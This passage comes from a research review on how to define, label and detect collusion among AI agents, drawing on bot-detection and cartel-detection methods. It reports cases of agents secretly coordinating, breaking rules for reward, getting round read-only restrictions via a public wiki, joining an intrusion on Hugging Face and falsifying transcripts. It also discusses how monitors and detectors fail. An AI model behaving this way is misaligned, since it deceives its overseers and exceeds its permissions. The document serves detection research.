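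This definition doesn't require an intent to deceive. Motwani and colleagues explain why by splitting an agent's objective *J* into its success at the main goal, *g*, and the conditions it should respect along the way, *h*, so that *J* = *g* + *h*. Suppose a trading agent scores *g* = 10 by trading honestly and *g* = 14 by colluding, and loses 8 points through *h* if it is caught. Honest trading then scores 10, open collusion scores 14 − 8 = 6, and secret collusion scores 14. Training that rewards *J* will favour secret collusion, whether or not the agents can be said to want to deceive anyone. The argument assumes that overseers never catch secret collusion. If they caught it with probability *q*, it would score 14 − 8*q* on average, which beats honest trading only if *q* is below one half.

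With a rule-based definition, the person labelling cases doesn't have to judge an agent's motives, but someone has to write down the intended rules. "Secret" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use. Agents that set up a private message board, as in July 2026, may hide their messages without disguising them as anything else. Recording secrecy as a separate fact about each case is safer than building it into the definition, because agents can also break the rules openly.

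### Collusion as a loss to the group

Nakamura and colleagues define collusion by its result. Let *F* be the score that the operator wants the whole group to maximise, and let *x*\* be the set of choices the group makes when nobody colludes (ideally the best possible set). Now let a coalition *S* of two or more agents make its own choices, *x*ₛ, while everyone else's choices stay at a baseline, *b*. The coalition is "Δ-collusive" if

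*F*(*x*\*) − *F*(*x*ₛ, *b*) ≥ Δ,

where Δ is a number above zero that the auditor chooses. If the group normally scores 100 and the coalition's choices bring it down to 92, the coalition is collusive at Δ = 5 but not at Δ = 10. The count of collusive coalitions therefore depends on a threshold, as the count of bots did.

This formula has two weaknesses as a definition. The formula alone can't distinguish two conspirators from two incompetent agents who lower the score by the same amount. Some collusion also leaves the group's score intact. In a simulated hospital system, Nakamura and colleagues told some coalitions to benefit themselves without changing the overall result. When a coalition included the agent in charge of shared resources, the group usually did about as well as an honest group, and the coalition usually came out ahead of the other agents. The formula would miss these coalitions,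 but Nakamura and colleagues let an auditor replace *F* with another measure, such as the coalition advantage, which would detect them.

The definition matters most for unprompted collusion, in which agents with ordinary instructions receive a private channel and begin to favour each other. Of 19 models, 11 had a higher coalition advantage with the channel than without it, but the judge's rating of the messages rose by a point or more for only 2. When the instructions told the pair to maximise their own joint reward, the count was 15 on each measure. The figure of 11 is weak evidence by itself. If the channel had no effect and each model's coalition advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise about a third of the time, and 15 or more about 1% of the time.

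A real rise would not necessarily mean misconduct either. Nakamura and colleagues reproduce a private message in which an uninstructed agent tells its partner which task it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicating work, which any operator would want. As they acknowledge, their experiment can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to communicate, and two agents that can talk more may simply divide the work better.

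### Collusion on paper

Some agents made a collusive plan and then did not follow it. In a classroom scenario from Nakamura and colleagues, an agent proposes to its partner that they nudge the others into making posters and keep the light work for themselves. If the two then make posters anyway, Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper", or attempted collusion, which shows up only in the messages. Direct collusion shows up in both the messages and the actions, and hidden collusion only in the actions.

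A plan can fail because the agents coordinate badly, because they have no action that would carry it out, or because a safeguard stops them. In the hospital system, coalitions of departments alone had few useful actions and often failed where coalitions with the resource agent succeeded. Colluders can also interfere with each other. In a software ticket allocation task, some coalitions tried to influence the other agents by claiming authority over them. In the worst case, the colluders all pursued the same attractive ticket, and their regret rose by a factor of up to 2.65.

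Whether to count failed plans to collude depends on what the count is for. An operator deciding which agents to trust with more access should want to know about every plan, because a coalition that failed for lack of opportunity may succeed when it has one. An estimate of how much damage collusion does should leave the failures out. Labeling attempted collusion separately serves both purposes, while anyone using a single yes-or-no label has to choose between them.

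### High prices without an agreement

In work cited by Motwani and colleagues, Calvano and colleagues showed that pricing programs can learn to collude with no explicit channel of communication. The programs were trained by Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer later studied the same problem in language models that set prices.

Suppose two sellers use programs to set their prices, and each earns 10 a day at the competitive price and 15 a day if both charge more. If one undercuts the other, it earns 18 for one day, but the other then cuts its price too and both go back to 10. After a few such episodes, a program that tracks only its own profits can learn to keep charging the high price. Customers then pay as much as they would to a cartel, even though neither program has agreed to anything.

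A high price doesn't prove collusion. Abada and Lambin suggest that seemingly collusive prices may come from programs that explored too few alternatives and never learned that a lower price would earn more. An investigator could tell the two apart by cutting one seller's price and watching the other seller. If the other seller punishes the cut and later returns to the high price, it is helping to sustain that price. If it doesn't react, it probably isn't.

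Pricing also raises the question of whose approval matters. A definition based on the operator's wishes works when one company's agents collude against that company, but rival sellers' agents collude against customers, and the sellers who operate them may approve. Across a market, the rules therefore have to come from competition law.

### What to count

The base rate of collusion depends on the unit counted, even when everyone agrees on which agents colluded. Suppose a sample consists of one episode in which three of eight agents collude. The rate is 100% if the unit is the episode, 37.5% if it is the agent, and 11% if it is the pair, since three of the 28 possible pairs consist of two colluders. Counting pairs also makes the rate depend on how the colluders are grouped. Four agents in one conspiracy form six colluding pairs, but four agents split into two separate conspiracies form only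 two. Anyone who reports a rate of collusion should therefore state the unit.

### Why acting alike is not collusion

Newer social bots had become hard to tell from people. In an experiment Cresci describes, experienced social media users recognised 91% of older bots but only 24% of newer ones. From about 2012, several teams stopped judging accounts one at a time and began looking for groups that acted in step, on the theory that one operator can make each bot look human but still has to make them work together. This approach brought a new kind of false alarm. Cresci warned that it might flag highly coordinated humans as automated.

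Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, treat "a surprising lack of independence" as evidence of coordination. They link accounts that share some trace, such as the same images or the same sequence of hashtags, and group them into clusters. On one day before the 2018 US midterm elections, the largest cluster contained 404 accounts that had called for gun control through an app named Backfire Trump. In tweets about the 2019 Hong Kong protests, the method found clusters on both sides, totaling 315 accounts. Many of the accounts in these clusters behaved like humans. Pacheco and colleagues state that their method can't establish whether coordination is malicious. They also note that share buttons on news sites produce identical messages from strangers.

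Their filters add to the problem. In three of the five case studies, the filter kept the most similar 0.5% or 1% of links between accounts. Such a filter always keeps some links, even if every account acted independently.

Platforms disagreed about coordination much as researchers had disagreed about bots. In June 2020 many teenagers on TikTok reserved tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa that they did not plan to attend. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against this under its policy on "coordinated inauthentic behavior", because the teenagers did not use fake accounts or mislead Facebook's users. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) recounts this case and adds that Google and Twitter classed a Chinese propaganda campaign called Spamouflage as an influence or information operation, while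 Reddit did not consider it a violation of its rules.

Mannocci and colleagues also found that academic definitions tend to follow the detection method. One study defines coordination as repeatedly retweeting the same posts, and another as using the same hashtag within a short time. A definition like that makes false alarms impossible, since whatever the tool finds counts as coordination. A team that defined collusion as a high coalition advantage, or as a high score on an activation probe, would have the same problem.

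### How often honest agents agree

AI agents have more innocent reasons to act alike than people do, even activists who share a cause, because the agents may have the same model, prompt and documents. Most of Nakamura and colleagues' experiments used teams built on a single model, and an operator may well build a team the same way.

Suppose 100 honest agents each make the same ten yes-or-no decisions. Each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two agents agree on a decision if both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so they agree with probability 0.82. They agree on all ten with probability 0.82¹⁰, or about 0.137. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, so about 680 pairs will have identical records. An auditor who treated perfect agreement as a sign of collusion would wrongly suspect all of these pairs.

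Shared errors raise this number. The table holds each agent's accuracy at 90% and varies only how often a second agent is wrong when the first one is.

| When one agent is wrong, the other is also wrong | Chance of agreeing on one decision | Pairs that agree on all 10 | Pairs that agree on all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time (independent errors) | 0.82 | 680 | 0.2 |
| 55% of the time | 0.91 | 1,930 | 44 |
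| 91% of the time | 0.982 | 4,130 | 2,000 |

If errors are independent, a longer record solves the problem, because it's very unlikely that any honest pair will agree on 50 decisions in a row. If the agents usually share their errors, about 2,000 honest pairs will still agree on all 50. Honest agents have good reason to agree on the right answer, so an auditor might look only at decisions where both agents were wrong. That helps with independent agents, which are both wrong on 1% of decisions, but two agents in the bottom row are both wrong on 9.1% of decisions without any contact.

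### Null models

The figure of 0.82 comes from a null model, a description of how agents or accounts would behave if they weren't coordinating. An auditor compares the observed behaviour with the null model and calculates a p-value, the chance of seeing at least that much similarity if the null model is right. The table shows that when agents share errors, a null model that assumes independence is wrong, and an auditor who uses it will treat ordinary behaviour as nearly impossible.

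Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, build a null model for hashtags by listing every use of a hashtag by an account and, in effect, shuffling the hashtags at random. Each account keeps its level of activity and each hashtag keeps its popularity, but any link between particular accounts and particular hashtags disappears. The p-value for a pair of accounts is roughly the share of shuffled versions in which the two are at least as similar as they are in the real data.

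In data on an information operation from Cuba, two pairs of accounts had nearly the same similarity, about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, so any fixed similarity threshold would treat them alike. But the less active pair had a p-value below 0.01, which means its similarity was surprising, while the more active pair had a p-value above 0.9, which means most random versions were at least as similar. The p-values differ because more active accounts overlap more by chance. Two accounts that use hashtags 500 times each typically have a chance similarity above 0.9, compared with about 0.2 for two accounts that use them ten times each.

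Detection was still unreliable with the better comparison. Across nine operations, the best version of the method averaged an AUROC of about 0.75. On one Iranian operation, six of the eight versions ranked accounts worse than chance.

The choice of null model can also decide the result. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, studied 26 labelled operations and seven kinds of action, such as sharing a link or reposting a post. They measured how closely in time pairs of accounts acted on the same item, and compared this with four null models. The loosest model preserves only the overall period of activity, so any other timing pattern counts as a sign of coordination. Under this model, detection should have been easy in 84% of the combinations of operation and action. Under the strictest model, which also accounts for when each item was popular, the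 figure was 36%.

Neither figure is simply right. The strict model described the behaviour of ordinary accounts more accurately, but it also treated much of the real coordination as normal. This was partly because the data included only a sample of ordinary accounts, so many items had just two users and the model could not detect anything unusual in their timing.

Iannucci and colleagues also show why a tight cluster is poor evidence of collusion. Their search methods found a significantly dense cluster in nearly every case, whether or not that cluster was the operation. In six cases under the loosest model, theory predicted that detection was impossible. The search still found a dense cluster in all six, but it never picked out the operation's accounts better than chance.

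### The economists' test for bid-rigging

Economists had faced the same difficulty with cartels, because competing firms with similar costs submit similar bids. In *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, Bajari and Ye (2003) derived two conditions that competitive bids should meet. The first is conditional independence, which means that bids should be unrelated after accounting for the cost information all bidders can see. Two firms may both bid high on a road contract because the site is far away, but if both keep bidding above what distance and spare capacity predict, and always on the same contracts, something else links them. The second is exchangeability, which means that a firm's bid may depend on its rivals' costs but not on who the rivals are. A firm fails this test if it bids less aggressively against one competitor than against others with the same costs.

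Bajari and Ye applied the tests to firms that bid for road maintenance in the American Midwest. Two pairs of firms, three firms in all, failed at least one test, and authorities had previously sanctioned the owners of all three for bid-rigging. But when Bajari and Ye compared the profit margins collusion would imply with those industry experts considered plausible, competition was by far the more probable explanation. They treat a failed test as a reason to investigate further, and they warn that a clever cartel could submit bids that pass both tests.

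The independence and exchangeability tests each missed most of the colluding pairs in a Swiss cartel. From 1999 to April 2005, every road builder in the canton of Ticino took part in rigging every contract, and the firms met weekly to decide who would win. Imhof (2017), in *Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels*, ran both tests on these bids. 89% of pairs passed the independence test and 68% passed the exchangeability test. When Imhof kept only the contracts that one member of a pair had won while the other submitted a deliberately losing bid, 69% of pairs failed the independence test.

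Both conditions also apply to agents. An auditor can check whether two agents' choices are still related after allowing for the model, prompt and evidence they share, and whether an agent responds differently to the same argument depending on which agent makes it. Imhof's result suggests concentrating on decisions where one agent stands to gain from another's help. It also suggests caution when a whole group may be colluding, since the auditor then has no honest members for comparison.

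An operator can build a better null model than any of these researchers could, by rerunning episodes with the same agents and cases but without the suspected private channel. The reruns should keep the public discussion, because agents that hear the same arguments have a legitimate reason to converge. If the agents agree just as often without the private channel, the channel doesn't explain their agreement, but they may still be colluding. Motwani and colleagues point out that agents may settle on a shared code without communicating, by choosing whatever option stands out to both of them. Copies of one model might do so in the reruns too, and the operator would then mistake their collusion for ordinary similarity.

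### A coding rule

The rule below is for agents that work for one operator. A person classifies each episode by answering three questions in order.

1. Did any agents pursue an end that the operator had not approved? Judge this from the task and permissions as the operator wrote them. If not, code "no collusion".
2. Did at least two agents work together toward that end? Messages can establish this, and so can a dependence between the agents that goes beyond what a suitable null model predicts. Similar behaviour alone is not enough. If not, code "no collusion".
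3. Did any of them act on it? If so, code "collusion". If they only planned it, code "attempted collusion".

The coder also records which agents took part, whether they were instructed to collude, whether they hid their communication and whether they caused harm, but none of these facts changes the code. Cresci and colleagues recommend that several people label bots independently using a published set of rules, and doing the same here would show where this rule is unclear.

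| Case | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents use a private channel to divide their tasks and avoid duplicates | No collusion | The operator wants this result |
| Three agents receive an instruction to steer a committee to the wrong option; one refuses and two campaign for it | Collusion, two members | The two worked together and acted; the third declined |
| Two agents agree in private to leave the hard work to others, then do their full share | Attempted collusion | They made a plan and did not act on it |
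| Forty copies of one model approve the same faulty invoice without contact, and do so again when run separately | No collusion | They share an error |
| Two rival sellers' agents, each told to maximise profit, keep prices high without messages | Outside the rule | They have different operators, who may welcome the result |

The first case would be harder to code if the operator had banned private channels. The agents would then have broken a rule to do what the operator wanted, and the coder should record the breach but not call it collusion, because the operator still approved of the goal. To code the last case, a competition authority could answer the first question by what the law requires instead of what the operator approves. It would then need evidence for the second question, such as one seller punishing the other's price cuts, because both prices could also be high if neither program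 had ever tried a lower one.

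## Finding labelled cases of collusion

To apply a coding rule or to train and test a detector, researchers must find episodes whose true class they can establish without the detector. Bot researchers collected labelled accounts in several ways, each of which favoured some kinds of bot. Collusion researchers stage most of their cases, and the best-documented real ones were discovered because they were large or did damage.

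### Where bot labels came from

A honeypot attracts bots that contact strangers indiscriminately, but it misses a bot that only retweets one politician, because that bot would not contact a decoy. The bots it catches therefore tend to be alike. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) found that a few yes-or-no questions could separate bots from humans with 91% accuracy in the honeypot collection that Varol and colleagues had started from.

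Researchers who buy followers from a vendor can be nearly certain that the accounts are fake, but their sample contains only the kinds of account that the vendor sells. Fake followers do little except follow other accounts, so a detector that recognises them may fail on other kinds of bot, as Botometer's second version did on the Bursty Bots.

Self-declared bots also have dependable labels, since few people would pretend that their account is automated. But these bots don't pass for people, so testing a detector on them doesn't measure how well it finds bots that do.

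For most datasets, the researchers or paid crowdworkers judged by eye whether each account was a bot. Hays and colleagues point out that this assumes people are very good at recognising bots, and that neither the datasets nor the wider literature provides robust evidence that they are. In the experiment Cresci describes, people missed most of the newer bots. Annotators often agree, but the same bot may fool them all. Some teams also left out accounts that annotators disagreed on, which removed the hardest cases from the test.

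People are also more likely to call an account a bot if it expresses views they oppose. Wischnewski and colleagues reported evidence of this in 2021, and Hays and colleagues describe the bias as systematic. Suppose annotators label 1,000 accounts that all belong to people, half of whom share the annotators' politics. If they mistake 5% of their own side and 15% of the other side for bots, they wrongly label 25 accounts on their own side and 75 on the other. A classifier trained on these labels could learn to treat the other side's slogans as a sign of automation. Annotators with the same politics would make many of the same mistakes, so measuring how often they agree would not reveal the problem.

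Platforms' lists of removed accounts are based on data that outsiders lack. However, Hays and colleagues note that platforms keep their removal systems secret and may have reasons to misstate how common bots are. The lists also include only accounts that the platforms caught breaking their rules. A detector that does well on such a list may have learned to find the accounts that the platform could already find.

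The accounts labelled "human" are also biased. One team searched Twitter for accounts that spread known malicious links and labelled them spambots. It labelled other accounts from the same search genuine because they had not posted such a link. In another widely used dataset, a single yes-or-no question separated bots from humans with 98% accuracy. One such question worked because the human accounts came from a project on natural disasters and had all tweeted the word "earthquake".

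Many labelled sets also contain far fewer independent cases than accounts. One consists of spam accounts that promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome in 2014, and another of accounts that one person ran to spread right-wing messages in the United States. Testing a detector on either set can only show whether it recognises that one campaign.

### Collusion that experimenters ordered

When researchers instruct agents to collude, as when they buy fake followers, they know where the cases came from but get only the kind they requested. NARCBench, a benchmark by Rose and colleagues, has three tiers and runs each scenario once with colluders and once without.

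| Tier | Task | Runs | Evidence that the agents colluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | A committee of four votes between two options, in 50 scenarios from 17 domains such as medicine and finance | 100 | A language model's reading of the transcript, and whether every colluder voted for the assigned option |
| TRANSFER | Six other kinds of task, such as sabotaging a code review or slanting a news story, in six versions each | 72 | A manual reading of the transcript, and votes |
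| STEGO | Blackjack with a secret card-counting signal, in 20 games | 40 | Whether the bets follow the card count |

In a CORE run with collusion, as in Mohsin and Rahman's committee task, some agents secretly try to get the worse option chosen. The experimenters pick these agents at random and let them confer privately before the public discussion. Rose and colleagues check what the agents did, so they can tell a group that colluded from one that was told to collude but refused.

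The card-counting task has the best evidence of collusion, because the agent that receives the secret signal uses it to decide how much to bet. If its bets rise and fall with the count, the signal got through. This evidence doesn't depend on the messages or the models' activations, so it is a fair test of detectors that use either.

Rose and colleagues trained activation probes only on the committee task and then applied them to the card games. On each of four open-weight models, the best of their five methods reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Language models that read the transcripts could not tell collusive games from non-collusive ones without examples of the signalling. Given a few examples from the committee task, Claude Sonnet identified 11 of the 20 collusive games.

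The result is strong, but the test was small. Twenty collusive and 20 honest games make 400 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.99 means the probe ranked about four pairs wrongly. Twenty honest games are also too few to rule out a false positive rate of 14%, because a probe with that rate would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them. The best method differed between models, and an operator would have to choose a method before seeing the results. Every collusive game also contains an instruction to collude, which a probe might detect instead of the collusion.

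### Collusion that nobody ordered

*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) introduces an environment in which two agents repeatedly verify each other's work without being told to collude. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) describes this environment and uses a version of it. Each agent checks a piece of code for bugs, then accepts or rejects its partner's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has received its partner's complete log. But the logs are at least 2,000 characters long and a message can hold only 200, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject. Agents earn points when their verdicts match whether the partner did the task properly, and accepting usually earns more than rejecting.

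Cahyono reports that Shi and colleagues found collusion in 94% of trajectories (the series of episodes that one pair plays) across ten models. The collusion began either with an explicit agreement or with one agent privately relaxing the rule. The rate is high because the setting rewards agents for breaking a rule that they can't satisfy, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents collude elsewhere.

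Every acceptance in this environment breaks the rule, so it's easy to establish that an agent broke it. It's harder to show that two agents worked together. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive when both agents accept. A language model judge found an explicit agreement at the start of the collusion in only nine of the study's 45 pairs. In the other 36, each agent may have decided on its own that a summary was good enough.

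One of Cahyono's experiments helps to tell these apart. After the rewards stopped, Cahyono replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy that had no memory of earlier episodes. The fresh copies never accepted, but the agents that stayed still accepted in 73%, 99% and 56% of their verdicts across the three models, so they were not just keeping their side of a bargain. Two of the models accepted less often than they had with their old partners, which suggests that the partner mattered somewhat. Under the coding rule above, the pairs with an explicit agreement colluded, but many of the others would be hard to classify.

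Cahyono also ran 15 pairs per model for ten episodes without a reward, and no episode ended with both agents accepting. Those runs are useful as honest cases because the task is the same and the outcome confirms that the pairs did not collude.

Rose and colleagues ran the same environment with a different model, Qwen3, for 48 trajectories of ten rounds. They counted 229 of the 480 rounds as collusive, and a language model judge found that the agents stated the coordination in only 2 of them. The labels are too loose to support the conclusion that a monitor that reads text would miss almost all collusion. Rose and colleagues counted a round as collusive if at least one agent accepted. A round in which the other agent rejected doesn't fit their own definition of collusion, which requires a group of at least two, and there may have been no coordination to state. The judge also looked for statements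 of coordination in the agents' reasons for their verdicts and in their reflections, whereas Cahyono's explicit agreements took place in the chat. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know whether the agents colluded deliberately or just judged badly.

### Two incidents at OpenAI

In the spring and summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI communicated without permission in at least two places, a public wiki and an internal server.

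On 4 September 2026, a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. It documents about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most of the posts were on a little-used German-language wiki. The agents had to answer a timed series of questions by looking things up online. They were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

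The first person known to have noticed the posts was a moderator who, according to a timeline by the blogger Willison, mistook them for spam and cleaned them up on 2 June. According to TechSpot, the researchers uncovered the activity only in late August.

The researchers worked from the wiki's edit history, which is large but incomplete because the wiki doesn't save edits of 64 characters or fewer and some deleted pages are lost. They could not see the agents' reasoning, and they don't know whether the task was part of training or testing. They also had to infer who ran the agents. Nolan reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) that about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. An agent can choose any name, so the visitor log is better evidence. Addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the agents' activity stopped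 abruptly the next day.

The 18,000 posts cannot each be counted as an act of collusion. The agents began in May by posting lists of useful links, and did not start to message each other openly and work together to cheat until mid-June. To produce labelled cases, someone would have to work out which posts belonged to the same attempt and which agents took part in it.

OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan. It called the incident a case of misalignment similar to ones it had already disclosed, and said the industry has no standard for reporting such events. It denied that its lawyers had pressed employees to keep quiet, and promised to publish a reporting framework within weeks. It did not say when it learned of the posts.

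The second incident, the July attack on Hugging Face, was discovered through the damage it caused. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the two the next day. OpenAI's technical report also describes earlier signs. A team saw agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to such a board, but they decided the evaluation did not have to stop. Staff had evidence of unauthorised communication weeks before the attack, but those in charge of incident response did not understand what it meant.

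METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on a much fuller record than the wiki researchers had, with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' private reasoning. To check for gaps, the investigators took 100 random messages and tried to find the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They concluded that they had over 90% of what agents did on the main message board.

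But almost all the transcripts come from agents that used the board. OpenAI selected most of them by searching for the board's name, and the rest by searching for signs of the intrusion. It had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and METR had no comparable sample of those that never joined the board. Researchers can therefore use the transcripts to study what colluding agents do, but not to estimate how often a detector would wrongly flag agents that never joined. Agents had also deliberately falsified parts of over 7% of the transcripts, though only in small tests that were easy to spot.

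OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates and could redact anything that was not public, although METR reports that no redaction affected its conclusions except where noted. The investigation excluded earlier incidents in training and a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. In Nolan's article, the researcher David Krueger argues that groups like METR depend on the company's goodwill for access. METR says that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

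The investigators could not read everything, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. METR found no case of the agents lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed.

OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and promises to monitor its agents' reasoning more closely. It has already used lessons from the incident to make its monitor better at detecting this kind of behaviour. That is sensible, but the incident can no longer serve as an independent test of that monitor. Botometer's developers created the same problem when they trained the tool on accounts from Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's audit.

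### Why the known cases are unusual

Both incidents involved a great many messages in readable text. One took place on a public website, and the other harmed another company. Two agents that privately agree to favour one supplier leave no such evidence, so their collusion is much less likely to become known.

Suppose that agents collude in 100 groups, of which 10 are conspicuous and 90 are quiet. People discover half of the conspicuous groups but only 1% of the quiet ones. On average they find 5 conspicuous groups and 0.9 quiet ones, so about 85% of the known cases are conspicuous, compared with 10% of all cases. Now suppose a detector catches 95% of conspicuous groups and 20% of quiet ones. Its recall is about 84% on the known cases and 28% on all 100 groups. Collecting more cases in the same way would make the 84% estimate more precise but no closer to 28%.

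In principle, a researcher could correct for this by giving less conspicuous cases more weight. But the right weights depend on how likely each kind of case is to be found, which nobody knows. If some kinds are never found, weighting can't account for them, because there are no examples to weight.

Searching from a known case makes the problem worse, because it finds cases that resemble the first one. Within hours of the report on the wiki, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, had an AI agent search the web for the odd names and repeated phrases that the wiki agents had used. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by 10 September. Most of the finds were a handful of posts, and much of the activity had no independent confirmation. The search showed that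 the wiki was not the only such site, but it was unlikely to find agents that used different names or phrases, or a private channel.

Counting agents also overstates the evidence. About 1,200 agents used the July message board, but they all took the same cybersecurity test and shared a server, most ran the same model, and they copied one another's methods. Recognising all 1,200 would therefore show only that a detector works on one incident.

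### A labelling procedure

The procedure below produces labels for episodes from a working system or an experiment, using the coding rule from the previous section.

Researchers should label a random sample of all episodes on record, whatever their scores, as well as any that the detector flagged or someone reported. They should also record how each episode was chosen, because only the random sample can represent all the episodes on record.

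**Coders should have evidence that the detector doesn't use.** If a detector reads the public discussion and the coders read nothing else, the same innocent-looking message can mislead both. Coders should also see records of the agents' actions, any private messages, and reruns without the suspected channel. Nakamura and colleagues hold that an auditor needs evidence of a collusive action, not just talk of one, so the records of actions are especially valuable. A language model can help search long transcripts, but given METR's experience, people should check a random sample of its work, including passages it did not pick out.

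Two people should code each episode separately. They should not know the detector's score, each other's answers, or whether an experimenter told any agent to collude. Coders who have read a secret instruction to collude may see its effects even in an agent that declined to collude. They need to know the task and the permissions the operator gave, since the first question in the coding rule depends on them.

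**The coders' agreement should be corrected for chance.** When collusion is rare, two coders will agree on most episodes just by answering "no collusion" nearly every time. Suppose they code 100 episodes as follows.

| | Coder B: collusion | Coder B: no collusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: collusion** | 4 | 4 |
| **Coder A: no collusion** | 4 | 88 |

The two coders agree on 92% of episodes, but each answered "collusion" 8% of the time, so they would agree on 0.08² + 0.92², or about 85%, by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved: (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is so low because both coders saw collusion in only four of the 12 episodes where at least one did, as the table shows.

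A low kappa usually means the rule is unclear or there is too little evidence. Even when kappa is high, the labels can be wrong because coders can share a bias, as annotators did against accounts whose politics they disliked. Coders who already believe a particular company's model is dangerous might be biased too, so it helps to remove model and company names from the transcripts.

The labels should include an "undecided" class. A third person can settle disagreements that come from an oversight, but some episodes will remain unclear, including many in which two agents accept each other's work without having agreed to do so. Dropping these episodes, as Varol and colleagues did with undecided accounts, makes the detector look better than it is. It's better to calculate each result twice, counting the undecided episodes first as honest and then as collusive. If a detector flags 20 episodes,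 of which 12 are collusive, 5 honest and 3 undecided, its precision is between 60% (12 of 20) and 75% (15 of 20).

Agents may collude even when nobody told them to, so some episodes labelled honest may be collusive. A few such mistakes can badly distort the measured false positive rate when the true rate is low. If 10 of 1,000 "honest" episodes are really collusive, and the detector flags those 10 along with 10 that are truly honest, its false positive rate appears to be 2% (20 of 1,000) when it is really about 1% (10 of 990). Coders should therefore examine a random sample of the episodes labelled honest as closely as they examine the others. If they examine 300 and find no collusion, as many as 1% of the episodes labelled honest could still be collusive.

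### What each source can support

| Source | Can support | Cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Recall on bots that approach strangers | Recall on bots that don't |
| Bought followers | Recall on the fake accounts that one vendor sells | Recall on bots with other jobs |
| Self-declared bots | Whether a detector recognises open automation | Recall on bots that pose as people |
| Crowdworkers and other annotators | Precision and recall for bots that people can recognise | Accuracy on bots that fool people, or a fair comparison of political groups |
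| Takedown lists | Recall on accounts that a platform caught | Recall on accounts it missed, or the total number of bots |
| NARCBench | Comparisons of detectors on instructed collusion with known members | How often agents collude, or recall on collusion that nobody ordered |
| Shi and colleagues' environment | Tests on rule-breaking that nobody ordered, with honest runs of the same task | Recall on collusion, unless coders establish that the agents worked together |
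| The wiki posts | Proof that agents colluded outside a staged test, and examples of their messages | The agents' reasoning, a detector's recall, or the rate of collusion |
| The Hugging Face records | A detailed test case for a detector that nobody has tuned on the incident | A false positive rate, or recall on quieter collusion |

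## Checking that a detector reads collusion and not a by-product of the test

A detector can score well on correctly labelled cases for the wrong reason. In almost any collection, positive and negative cases differ in ways that have nothing to do with bots or collusion, and a learning algorithm uses whatever separates the two groups best. Bot researchers had this problem with their benchmark datasets. In November 2026, Mohsin and Rahman found the same problem in activation probes for collusion by testing them on agents that had refused an instruction to collude.

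### A very simple rule and somebody else's data

In cresci-2017, one of the most widely used datasets in bot research, checking for the word "earthquake" identified the humans. The best published model, a deep neural network with near-perfect accuracy, was only two percentage points better than this check, and Hays and colleagues found a different check that did about as well. A classifier that learned to look for the word would not help recognise people who have never mentioned an earthquake.

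Hays and colleagues repeated the exercise on other benchmarks, using decision trees at most four questions deep. Ten of the benchmarks had a published result to compare with, and on seven of those the tree's accuracy was within five percentage points of the best model's. On TwiBot-20, a tree based only on whether Twitter had verified the account was right 82% of the time, five points below the best model. The makers of TwiBot-20 had started from well-known users and automatically labelled every verified account human.

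A simple rule may be accurate because bots really are easy to recognise or because of how one team assembled its dataset, and only in the first case should it work on any collection of accounts. To find out which, Hays and colleagues trained a random forest on nine of ten datasets and tested it on the tenth, leaving out each dataset in turn. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. Balanced accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.57 on six of the datasets. It was higher on the other four, between 0.62 and 0.84, probably because those datasets shared accounts with the training data or came from teams that collected and labelled accounts in similar ways.

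The forest used only four features, such as the numbers of followers and tweets, because few others were available in nearly every dataset. A model with more features might have done better on the dataset left out of training. But the same four features gave a balanced accuracy of 0.71 to 0.83 on new accounts from the training datasets, so they contained plenty of information about those datasets but very little about the others.

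A detector may perform poorly on new data simply because the new data contain a different kind of bot. To test whether the datasets themselves were at fault, Hays and colleagues also looked within single kinds of bot. Among spam bots alone, a shallow decision tree could identify which of seven datasets an account came from with 97% accuracy. Each dataset therefore covered a narrow and recognisable group of spam bots, and adding more datasets of the same sort would not produce a representative sample.

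### Agents that refuse to collude

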